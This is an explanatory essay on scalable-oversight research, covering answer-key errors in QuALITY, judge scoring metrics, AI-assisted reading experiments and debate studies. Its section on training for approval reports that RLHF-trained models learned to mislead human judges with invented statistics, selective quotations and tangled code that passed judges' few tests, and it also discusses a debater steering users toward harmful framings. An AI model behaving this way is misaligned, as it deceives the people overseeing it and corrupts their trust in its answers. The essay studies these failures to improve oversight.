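In 2021, the best model that Pang and colleagues tested matched the key on 55.4 per cent of the questions. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave the whole passage to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which matched the key on 91.2 per cent of the 2,086 development questions. The untimed readers who built the key agreed with it at the same rate. The new readers' rate of 93.5 per cent is higher, but it comes from a vote of three people.

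More recent papers often use QuALITY to test small models, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models perform. With the full text, Google's Gemma-3-12B scores 70.6 per cent in *The KV-Surgeon* (2026), and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scores about 64 per cent in *ARC-KV* (2026). The public leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain doesn't show this either. It was last updated in September 2024, and the best AI system on it scores 83.1 per cent. GPT-4o is two years old and came within about two points of the new readers, so the best models of late 2026 would probably outscore them.

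The more accurate a model is, the more likely it is that the key is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the key is right on 97 per cent of questions and the model's mistakes are independent of the key's. Ignoring questions that both get wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would be right in 22 per cent of its disagreements with the key. A model with 97 per cent accuracy would be right in half of them, and one with 99 per cent accuracy in three quarters.

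Researchers have seen this happen with other tests. *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of whether models can recognise idioms, found that human annotators accepted many of the larger models' supposedly wrong answers. The larger models made so few real mistakes that bad labels accounted for much of their apparent error, so the finding does not imply that most labels were bad. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, points out that wrong keys can make models appear to have stopped improving, because strong systems lose points on questions that weak systems get wrong anyway.

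A high score does not prove careful reading, however. If 3 per cent of the keys were wrong, a model that always chose the true answer would score 97 per cent, and a model that scored 99 per cent would have to be matching some of the errors. It might have memorised them, since the answers to the training and development questions are public, or it might have learned the question writers' habits. On the leaderboard, a model given only the questions and options, without the story, scored 43.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

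Agreement among several models doesn't prove the key wrong either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, looked for questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these by searching authoritative sources. It judged the key right in 65.4 per cent and wrong in 23.8 per cent, with most of the rest uncertain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar pattern on some questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test for which two independent experts had to answer each question correctly. Weaker models guessed almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer.

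### An audit of questions written by physicists

Experts can produce a much worse key than QuALITY's. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers review six physics tests, matching each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions contributed by experts, the reviewers examined the 98 questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed eight failures to the model, four to the grading software, and 86 to a defective question or reference answer. On another test, of condensed matter theory, they had to repair 29 of the 50 questions and discard one.

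The writer of a physics problem may leave out a boundary condition or convention that the answer depends on, and there is no text in which to look it up, as there usually is for a question about a story. Some other answer keys have fewer errors. Researchers checked 481 questions from *ListQA* (2026) against the Wikipedia tables that supply its answers and found eight errors, or 1.7 per cent. Keys for reading tests with free-form answers can be unreliable, because it is hard to list every acceptable response. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports problems with up to 30 per cent of the examples in three such datasets, counting badly worded questions as well as wrong answers. QuALITY is multiple-choice, so its key doesn't need to list every acceptable response.

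Removing the flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. Most of that rise comes from the smaller number of questions, since the model answered the equivalent of about 95 out of 202 correctly before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it. The reviewers looked only at the model's failures on this test. An audit like this can remove errors that count against the model, but it misses any question where the model was marked correct for agreeing with a wrong key.

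Even a careful review can miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signs of inconsistency in models' answers to choose questions for an expert to examine. The expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed.

The same approach would take little work for QuALITY. If a model matched the key on 95 per cent of the development questions, people would have about 100 left to check against the stories. They could also check a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree, to look for mistakes that the two share.

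## Scoring a timed judge against the key

Researchers use the key to report several measures of a judge's performance, including accuracy, because different uses of the verdicts call for different measures.

### Accuracy and false positives

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, and a judge has a few minutes to accept or reject each answer. According to the key, 60 of the answers are right and 40 are wrong.

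| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |

This judge correctly accepted 54 answers and correctly rejected 24, an accuracy of 78 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the judge accepted, here 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 16 out of 70, or 23 per cent. That share also depends on how often the AI system is right. If the system had been right 90 times out of 100 and the judge had been equally careful, the judge would have accepted 81 right answers and four wrong ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of the accepted answers would then be wrong, although the judge would still miss 40 per cent of the mistakes. A developer who trains a model on the accepted answers needs to know what share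 of them are wrong, while someone testing whether the judge can catch errors needs the false positive rate.

A judge who misses every error can still have fairly high accuracy. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave each participant four questions, three of which a language model had answered correctly. A participant who always took the model's answer would have been 75 per cent accurate, but would have had a false positive rate of 100 per cent because they accepted the only wrong answer.

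Without a key, the experimenter would have only the last column of the table, which gives an approval rate of 70 per cent. That rate rises by the same amount whether the judge accepts one more right answer or one more wrong one.

### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who says "80 per cent sure" on 50 questions should be right on about 40 of them. If they are right on only 35, they are overconfident by ten points at that level.

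Bowman and colleagues let participants choose among five levels of confidence, from 25 per cent (a pure guess among four options) to 100 per cent. They calculated the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy at each level, then averaged the five differences to get a calibration error. Each level counts equally, so a few answers at a level the judge rarely used can change the result a lot.

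Good calibration doesn't require any skill at the task. On questions with two options, a judge who picks answers by coin toss and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration matters when somebody has to decide which verdicts to rely on and which to check again.

### The share of the gap closed

An accuracy of 77 per cent means little without knowing how well the judge would have done alone, and how well a person with unlimited time would have done. The share of the gap closed puts the three figures together:

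share closed = (accuracy with the protocol − timed accuracy alone) / (untimed accuracy − timed accuracy alone).

If timed judges are right 50 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with help, and untimed readers are right 90 per cent of the time, the help has closed half of the gap. The share of the gap closed is negative if the help makes judges less accurate.

The measure depends on the scores at both ends of the gap, so comparing it across experiments is risky. Judges who guess get half the questions right with two options and a quarter with four. A longer time limit also raises the starting score, which leaves a smaller gap to close.

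### Five minutes with an AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested their QuALITY participants on 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it. Every question had four options and a five-minute limit. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. The table gives their results, with the share of the gap calculated from a single person's unaided score.

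| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6 | 17 | 0 |
| Four people alone, pooled | 50.0 | 15 | 3 |
| Model asked directly | 59.2 | 7 | 24 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66.9 | 17 | 41 |
| One person with the model | 76.8 | 7 | 63 |
| Four people with the model, pooled | 86.0 | 11 | 83 |
| Untimed readers | 93.5 | – | 100 |

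A single assisted person closed about 63 per cent of the gap, calculated as (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9. The untimed figure, 93.5 per cent, is for the majority vote of the fresh readers who checked the key, on a different sample of questions. Individual untimed readers agreed with the key 91.2 per cent of the time, and using that figure instead, a single assisted person closed about 66 per cent of the gap.

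Comparing assisted people with the model matters as much as comparing them with untimed readers. Assisted people beat the model's best score by ten points, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers. According to their notes, they asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, or picked out an unusual term it had mentioned, then searched the story to check. They found it less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or rely on very weak evidence.

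Participants answered all the assisted questions first and could bring that practice to the unassisted ones, so the measured benefit of assistance is, if anything, too low. The effect of excluding the speed-reader is less certain. That person scored 89 per cent alone, and including them would have raised the average unaided score from 48.6 to about 57 per cent, making the gap smaller.

### Confident and wrong

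The assistant raised people's average confidence on QuALITY from 38 to 75 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 48.6 to 76.8 per cent. On average, people underestimated their accuracy when working alone and judged it about right with the assistant.

Bowman and colleagues pooled the four participants' answers by multiplying together the probabilities they had given to each option and choosing the option with the highest product. Suppose all four give option B a probability of 60 per cent and each of the other three options about 13 per cent. The product is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 for B and about 0.0003 for each of the others. Rescaled to add up to one, these products give B a probability of more than 99 per cent, although no participant was more than 60 per cent sure.

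This arithmetic would be justified if the four people made their mistakes independently, but they had all consulted the same model about the same story. The pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 78 of those answers (88 per cent) were right. An overseer who rechecked only the other 11 questions would have missed 11 of the 14 mistakes in the pooled answers.

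Some of those 11 may be errors in the key. If 3 per cent of the keys were wrong and the judges had found the true answer each time, that would account for about three of them. The sample is also small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 93 per cent, but even the top of that range is well below 99 per cent.

### When the assistant alone does better

Recchia and colleagues modelled a larger experiment on this one and got a less encouraging result. They recruited 192 people to answer questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the correct answers came from textbooks or, for Lojban, from a program that checks grammar. Participants gave a first answer alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. The experimenters told them that the model was usually but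 not always right, and passed on the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the chat and 71 per cent afterwards. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. Their final probabilities were less reliable, with an average Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329 for the other half. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

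Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data, which covered exam questions from MMLU as well as QuALITY. On the MMLU questions, people scored 57.2 per cent alone and 75.4 per cent with the assistant, but those who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to end up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working when the model can answer every question the person can.

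This explanation fits the exam questions better than QuALITY, where participants had no relevant knowledge to start with but could check the model against the story. But QuALITY now has a similar problem. A timed judge who copied the answers of GPT-4o, which matched the key on 91.2 per cent of questions, would close about 95 per cent of the gap. That judge would score higher on this measure than anyone in the 2022 experiment, despite doing no oversight. An experiment with a current model therefore has to report the model's accuracy alongside the judge's, as well as the judge's false positive rate on the questions the model gets wrong.

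### Arguments that did not help

Bowman and colleagues' assistant was meant to help, but in the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, half of the arguments supported wrong answers, and the judges had to work out which. To isolate the effect of the arguments, the experimenters compared three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations the writers had picked out, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The 194 judges rotated through the conditions without seeing the same question twice.

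Judges did best with quotations but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by how they had chosen the wrong option. For about half of the questions, both the timed and the untimed readers had found that option tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with only the story, 73.3 per cent with short quotations from it, and 71.7 per cent with the quotations and 500 characters of argument.

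The experiment was large enough that a benefit of several points would probably have shown up. The published data cover 1,472 questions, with three judges per question in each condition. The experimenters also mixed in easy questions to check that the judges were paying attention, and the typical judge got 89 per cent of them right.

Without a key, the arguments might well have looked useful. Judges with arguments typically finished in 57 seconds, compared with 69 for judges who had only the story. Of 91 judges surveyed, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had stopped trusting them or never had. But judges who reported using the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them. Judges were also slightly more likely to vote for longer arguments, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

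The null result may have occurred because the two writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments and extending the limit to five minutes per judgement. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, could choose an option or abstain. The bonuses at first favoured abstaining for anyone less than 60 per cent sure, and the threshold later rose to 75 per cent. After reading the counter-arguments, or after a second look at the quotations in the condition without arguments, the judges answered as follows.

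| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Right when they answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reason to abstain, quotations only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81 |
| Weak reason to abstain, with arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78 |
| Strong reason to abstain, quotations only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83 |
| Strong reason to abstain, with arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83 |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments is statistically significant, but under the weaker incentive, judges who read arguments abstained slightly less often, were wrong slightly more often, and were more often wrong with full confidence. An experimenter without the key would see only that arguments made judges slightly more willing to commit to an answer.

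The table also shows why experimenters have to say how they score abstentions. The stronger incentive made judges less accurate if abstentions count as mistakes (accuracy in the first condition fell from 74.8 to 66.7 per cent), but slightly more accurate if abstentions are excluded.

Poorly written arguments probably don't explain the result. Members of the research team read four of the stories and rated the quality of the arguments, and the average ratings were all above seven out of ten, for both right and wrong answers. They also noticed that some questions had one clearly true and one clearly false option, while others, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible options.

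### Later experiments on arguments and evidence

The finding that quotations help more than arguments has a parallel in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and scored them against labels from higher-quality human raters. People alone were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7 per cent. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they could see its explanation, verdict and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and the evidence it had found. With enough practice at the task, this help no longer made a difference.

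Some experiments have found that debate helps judges, in contrast to the null results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Two more recent experiments used topics that judges knew little about or had mistaken beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between AI systems, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. Debate also did more to align people's confidence with the facts.

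*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate condition, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after.

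The 16-point rise is weaker support for debate than it appears. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group happened to start below 50 per cent. If everyone in it had ignored their first opinion and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. The confidence interval for the final score, about 47 to 67 per cent, includes 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The COVID-19 experiment is more convincing on this point because its two groups started with nearly the same accuracy.

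The two null results apply to judges who had the text but little time to use it. They don't show that debate is useless to people who lack the text or the background knowledge.

### Training a model to win approval

In all of these experiments, the model stayed fixed while people judged it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to judges when a developer trains the model on human approval, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

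They started with Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and taught it to answer QuALITY questions with an argument for its choice. They then trained it to score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will approve of. They did this twice, once with a reward model trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about QuALITY questions, and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers.

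For the programming arm, Wen and colleagues used Deepseek-Coder-7B and the APPS collection of programming problems. Each problem comes with about 34 unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the output. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and the human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

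The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after this training, and none saw the same question twice. Thirty-five freelancers judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and the story on the screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who did badly in a practice round, including people who blindly agreed with the model. They scored the remaining judges on 250 questions per task.

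| | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after (%) | False positive rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from verdicts on QuALITY | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate cannot come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

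The judges used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying any less hard. A few gullible people didn't cause the result either, because the error rate rose for 71 and 76 per cent of judges in the two QuALITY settings and for 90 per cent in programming.

The answers suggest why people believed them. Before training, the model's defence of a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the model argued consistently for one option and supported it with invented statistics or well-chosen extracts from the story. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read. Judges relied on testing them instead, and some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge ran. In one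 case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program from before training, but the judge's tests revealed errors only in the earlier one.

### The same results without a key

A developer without a key would see only the approval figures, and all three models would appear to have improved by 6 to 14 points. The judges behind those figures were paid, had passed a screening test, and had not rushed.

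The published figures allow an estimate of what the additional approval consisted of. Accepting one more wrong answer raises approvals by one and errors by one. Accepting one more right answer raises approvals by one and lowers errors by one. If the number of correct answers stays the same, adding the two rises together cancels out the right answers and counts each wrong one twice, so

extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2.

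For programming, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 per 100 answers, the entire rise in approval. For QuALITY with the Chatbot Arena reward, it gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reward it gives 10.8, more than the six-point rise in approval, so the judges must also have accepted about five fewer right answers per 100. A two-point change in the share of correct answers would shift each estimate by only one point.

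The developer would not have spotted the problem from the judges' confidence either. On QuALITY, training increased the number of wrong answers that people accepted with 100 per cent confidence. Wen and colleagues advise against reading these confidence levels as true probabilities, because they set the programming bonuses to discourage "unsure". The change would still look to the developer like growing trust in a better model.

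They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its answers. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

### Faults in the training

The false positive rates describe how people reacted to a particular set of answers. They don't show whether ordinary training produces such answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised serious doubts that it does. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the QuALITY stories to a small fraction of their length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all.

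A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without the story can't check its answers, so the model can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with around 50 after the original training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters cannot check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but a developer would normally let the model read the document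 it has to answer questions about.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judging. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their result makes it unlikely that the QuALITY figures reflect what a competent developer would have got, even in 2024. The programming arm has milder faults. The training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read code.

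The programming arm is therefore the better evidence that training for approval can mislead people, though it used a seven-billion-parameter model and a reward based on two easy tests. A comparison by Wen and colleagues suggests that the reward was the cause. They retrained the models with the key as the reward, so that only correct answers were rewarded, and asked people to judge 160 of the questions. The share of correct answers rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under training for approval.

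## What is lost when no slower human knows the answer

Wen and colleagues could train a model to be correct instead of convincing because they had an answer key to use as the reward. Nobody has a key for a superhuman task. Its absence affects more than the final score, because experimenters also rely on the key while designing and running an experiment.

### The key's work before the final score

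Identifying the hard subset of QuALITY requires an answer key. Without one, experimenters could look for questions on which timed readers disagree, but they would miss the questions on which nearly all readers choose the same wrong answer, where a judge most needs help.

The answer key also supplies the right and wrong options that debaters defend. For grade-school maths problems, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 short programs per problem and ran them all. They used a program that produced the known answer as the right option and one that produced a different answer as the wrong option. If nobody knew the answer, an experimenter could still pair two programs that gave different answers, but both might be wrong.

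Experimenters can assign sides without using the key. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have picked by itself, and the other has to oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) go further by having one model, the proposer, write its own solution and another, the critic, agree or disagree with it. The experimenters then need the key only to score the judge's verdict.

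Giving judges feedback is harder without a key. Bowman and colleagues revealed the answer after every question, and they admit that this removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, because participants never had to work out when a way of questioning the model had become reliable enough to use. The feedback doesn't seem to have raised accuracy much, since average accuracy across the two tasks rose by 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But with only eight people answering 50 questions in each half, a real improvement of five points could have gone unnoticed.

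Bowman and colleagues also needed the key to decide whose answers to count. The speed-reader they excluded had scored 89 per cent alone, and for the exam questions they dropped a participant who had scored 84 per cent, against an average of 57 for the others. Without a key they would have seen only that one person answered differently from the rest. They concede that dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to notice when the assistant fails to help.

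Khan and colleagues deliberately selected their judges without using the answers to hard questions. They recruited 30 people and trained them for a week on 24 easy questions about *Slate* articles, showing them the correct answer each time. In the second week, the recruits judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and got no feedback. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They checked accuracy only afterwards, and ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

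That is encouraging, but they needed the answer key to find out that the selection had worked. The questions also came from the hard subset, which was chosen partly by using the key. On questions that mislead most people, selecting judges for agreement would favour those who make the common mistake.

Researchers also use the answer key to find mistakes worth studying. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind each of the 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 in their main test, which they could identify only because they had a key. In 67 per cent of these debates, the debater with the right answer had used the evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

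Finally, a team uses the key to decide when a method is good enough and where to try it. Before their main test, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments with human judges, varying the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments. In earlier work they had tried debate on ten other question sets, using judges and debaters that were copies of the same model with the same information. Debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on all but one set. They recommend QuALITY to other researchers partly because debate works there. Debate's good results on QuALITY therefore come partly from the choice of question set, though it makes sense to study a method where it has a chance of working.

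### What a right answer would be

For a typical QuALITY question, the events of the story, the conclusion careful readers reach and the answer the question writer intended all agree. On a superhuman task, the truth, the conclusion careful people reach and the answer the task writer intended can differ, so "correct" can mean any of the three.

Ground truth can mean a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as whether a compound is poisonous or whether an AI agent is scheming. A judge's verdicts then have a true accuracy, even if nobody can calculate it.

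The correct answer can also mean what people would conclude if they had far more time. An untimed reader, who has enough time to read the whole story, supplies this kind of answer. This is a natural standard for questions such as how strongly an experiment supports a theory, but the conclusion people reach can be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of physicists in 1880, given unlimited time to read, would probably have agreed that the aether existed. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed physicists' minds. People given more time may also never agree, in which case this standard gives no answer.

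In the third meaning, the answer depends on the values of the person asking. For example, an answer key can't hold a single right answer to whether a patient should accept a treatment that adds six months of life but causes constant nausea. Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading of a real user's ambiguous question depends on the user's situation, goals and reasons for asking, so debaters would have to know these things or find them out. A debater could also persuade the user to accept a framing of the question that works against the user's interests. Asking the user afterwards might not reveal the harm, because by then the user would agree with the verdict.

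An experiment on QuALITY can't distinguish a judge who is good at establishing facts from one who is good at predicting what readers conclude, because both will get the same score. Only the first skill would help them assess whether an AI agent is scheming.

### The argument from answerable questions

Researchers run these experiments in the hope that a protocol that works when they have a key will also work when they don't. The argument has three premises:

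1. A judge who lacks time, or lacks the text, resembles a person facing a superhuman task.
2. The protocol works for reasons that don't depend on people being able to answer the question.
3. The questions in the experiment are typical of those on which people will need oversight.

If all three are true, a protocol that brings timed judges close to the answer key should bring people close to the truth on superhuman tasks. The researchers are cautious about this. Michael and colleagues, for example, say their experiment addresses only a proxy for whether debate can help people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

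A judge in a time-limited experiment could follow every argument about a story if given the text and an afternoon to read it, but a judge facing a superhuman task might not be able to follow the arguments at all. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that on some questions, if both debaters argue as well as they can, their arguments will be too complex for the judge and the debate will end in stalemate.

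An error analysis by Kenton and colleagues illustrates this weakness. They gave language models logic puzzles in which every premise was on the page, then examined 12 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the refutation. Judges in the reading experiments also overlook good arguments, but they are capable of understanding them.

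When every untimed reader has chosen the same answer, the text must contain evidence that convinces ordinary people, so an honest debater only has to find it. On a superhuman task, there may be no such evidence, or none short enough to read.

Judges depend heavily on verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges quotations alone, arguments alone, or both, the judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. The researchers note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who had never read it couldn't tell. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing advanced AI will have an equivalent tool. The general knowledge a model absorbs in training doesn't come with passages to quote.

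In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges had to predict the question writer's answer, and they knew how the writers had produced the questions. When in doubt, a judge could consider what the writer probably had in mind or what sort of mistake the writer might have made. Judges would not have this help on a superhuman task, because no writer knows the answer.

A problem can be too hard for people to solve even when they can easily check each step of its solution. The original debate proposal was designed for such problems. Khan and colleagues explain that its judge has to rule on only one small component of the dispute. If a superhuman task breaks down into steps that people can judge, the premise may well hold for it. But judges in the QuALITY experiments weigh a whole transcript at once, so their success is little evidence about whether that kind of breakdown works.

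The questions in these experiments may not be typical, because experimenters choose ones that have a reliable key. Several teams discarded any QuALITY question on which the untimed readers disagreed. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available tests and passed over many because the labels were too unreliable. These choices are sensible for measuring accuracy, but they remove the questions on which careful people disagree, which are the most similar to the questions that will have no key.

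The topics are also narrow. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions, and on questions that draw on a much larger body of knowledge than a short story. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect been trained on the task. They expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model to do something quite different from what it was trained on.

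A little arithmetic shows how much the choice of questions can hide. Suppose a share s of the questions people will really ask resembles those in the experiment, and the judge's accuracy on these is a. If x is the unknown accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = sa + (1 − s)x.

If 70 per cent of the questions resemble those in the experiment (s = 0.7) and accuracy on them is 90 per cent (a = 0.9), overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent, depending on accuracy on the remaining questions (x). If only 20 per cent resemble them, the range is 18 to 98 per cent. If none do, the measured 90 per cent can't be used to estimate overall accuracy without assuming some connection between a and x.

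### Debate on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues looked for such a connection by extending debate from hidden-text reading to other kinds of task. They started from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which human judges who couldn't see the story matched the answer key 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate.

In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see the article the questions were about, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five tasks had no hidden information and covered general exam questions, common misconceptions, logic, graduate-level science and school maths. The ninth included an image that the judge and debaters could all see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker language models.

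Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it would be if the experimenters had not made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test, and the result depended on whether the judge was missing an article. When an article was missing, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four did better when they could read the article than they did with debate.

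When nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage of debate mostly disappeared. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters it judged. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues consider these last two judges the most informative, since they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Even the GPT-3.5 result would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges. On the image task, there was again no significant difference between debate and answering alone.

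One could have predicted from the QuALITY results alone that debate would beat both consultancy and no help at all on the other tasks. It did beat consultancy, but it was mostly no better than giving the judge no help. Most of debate's benefit on QuALITY seems to have come from getting hidden evidence to the judge.

The judges may be part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models have had little training in judging debates, because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. The researchers also didn't train the models to debate, whereas the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished training against the judge.

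In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which side to argue. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of those with nothing hidden and 71 per cent of those with images. Judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On the hidden-article tasks, the consultant's judges were still more accurate overall, because the consultant was so often right. A team without an answer key would not know how often the consultant was right, so it could not tell whether trusting it was safe.

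Replacing human judges with AI makes a large experiment affordable, but the experiment still needs an answer key. Kenton and colleagues scored every verdict against the labels that came with the question sets, and those labels have flaws. They examined 12 mistaken verdicts on the misconceptions task. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the "wrong" answer had read it in a way that supported that answer.

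### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks with nothing hidden, using newer models and the proposer–critic format. Their judges decided whether proposed solutions were correct for 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids.

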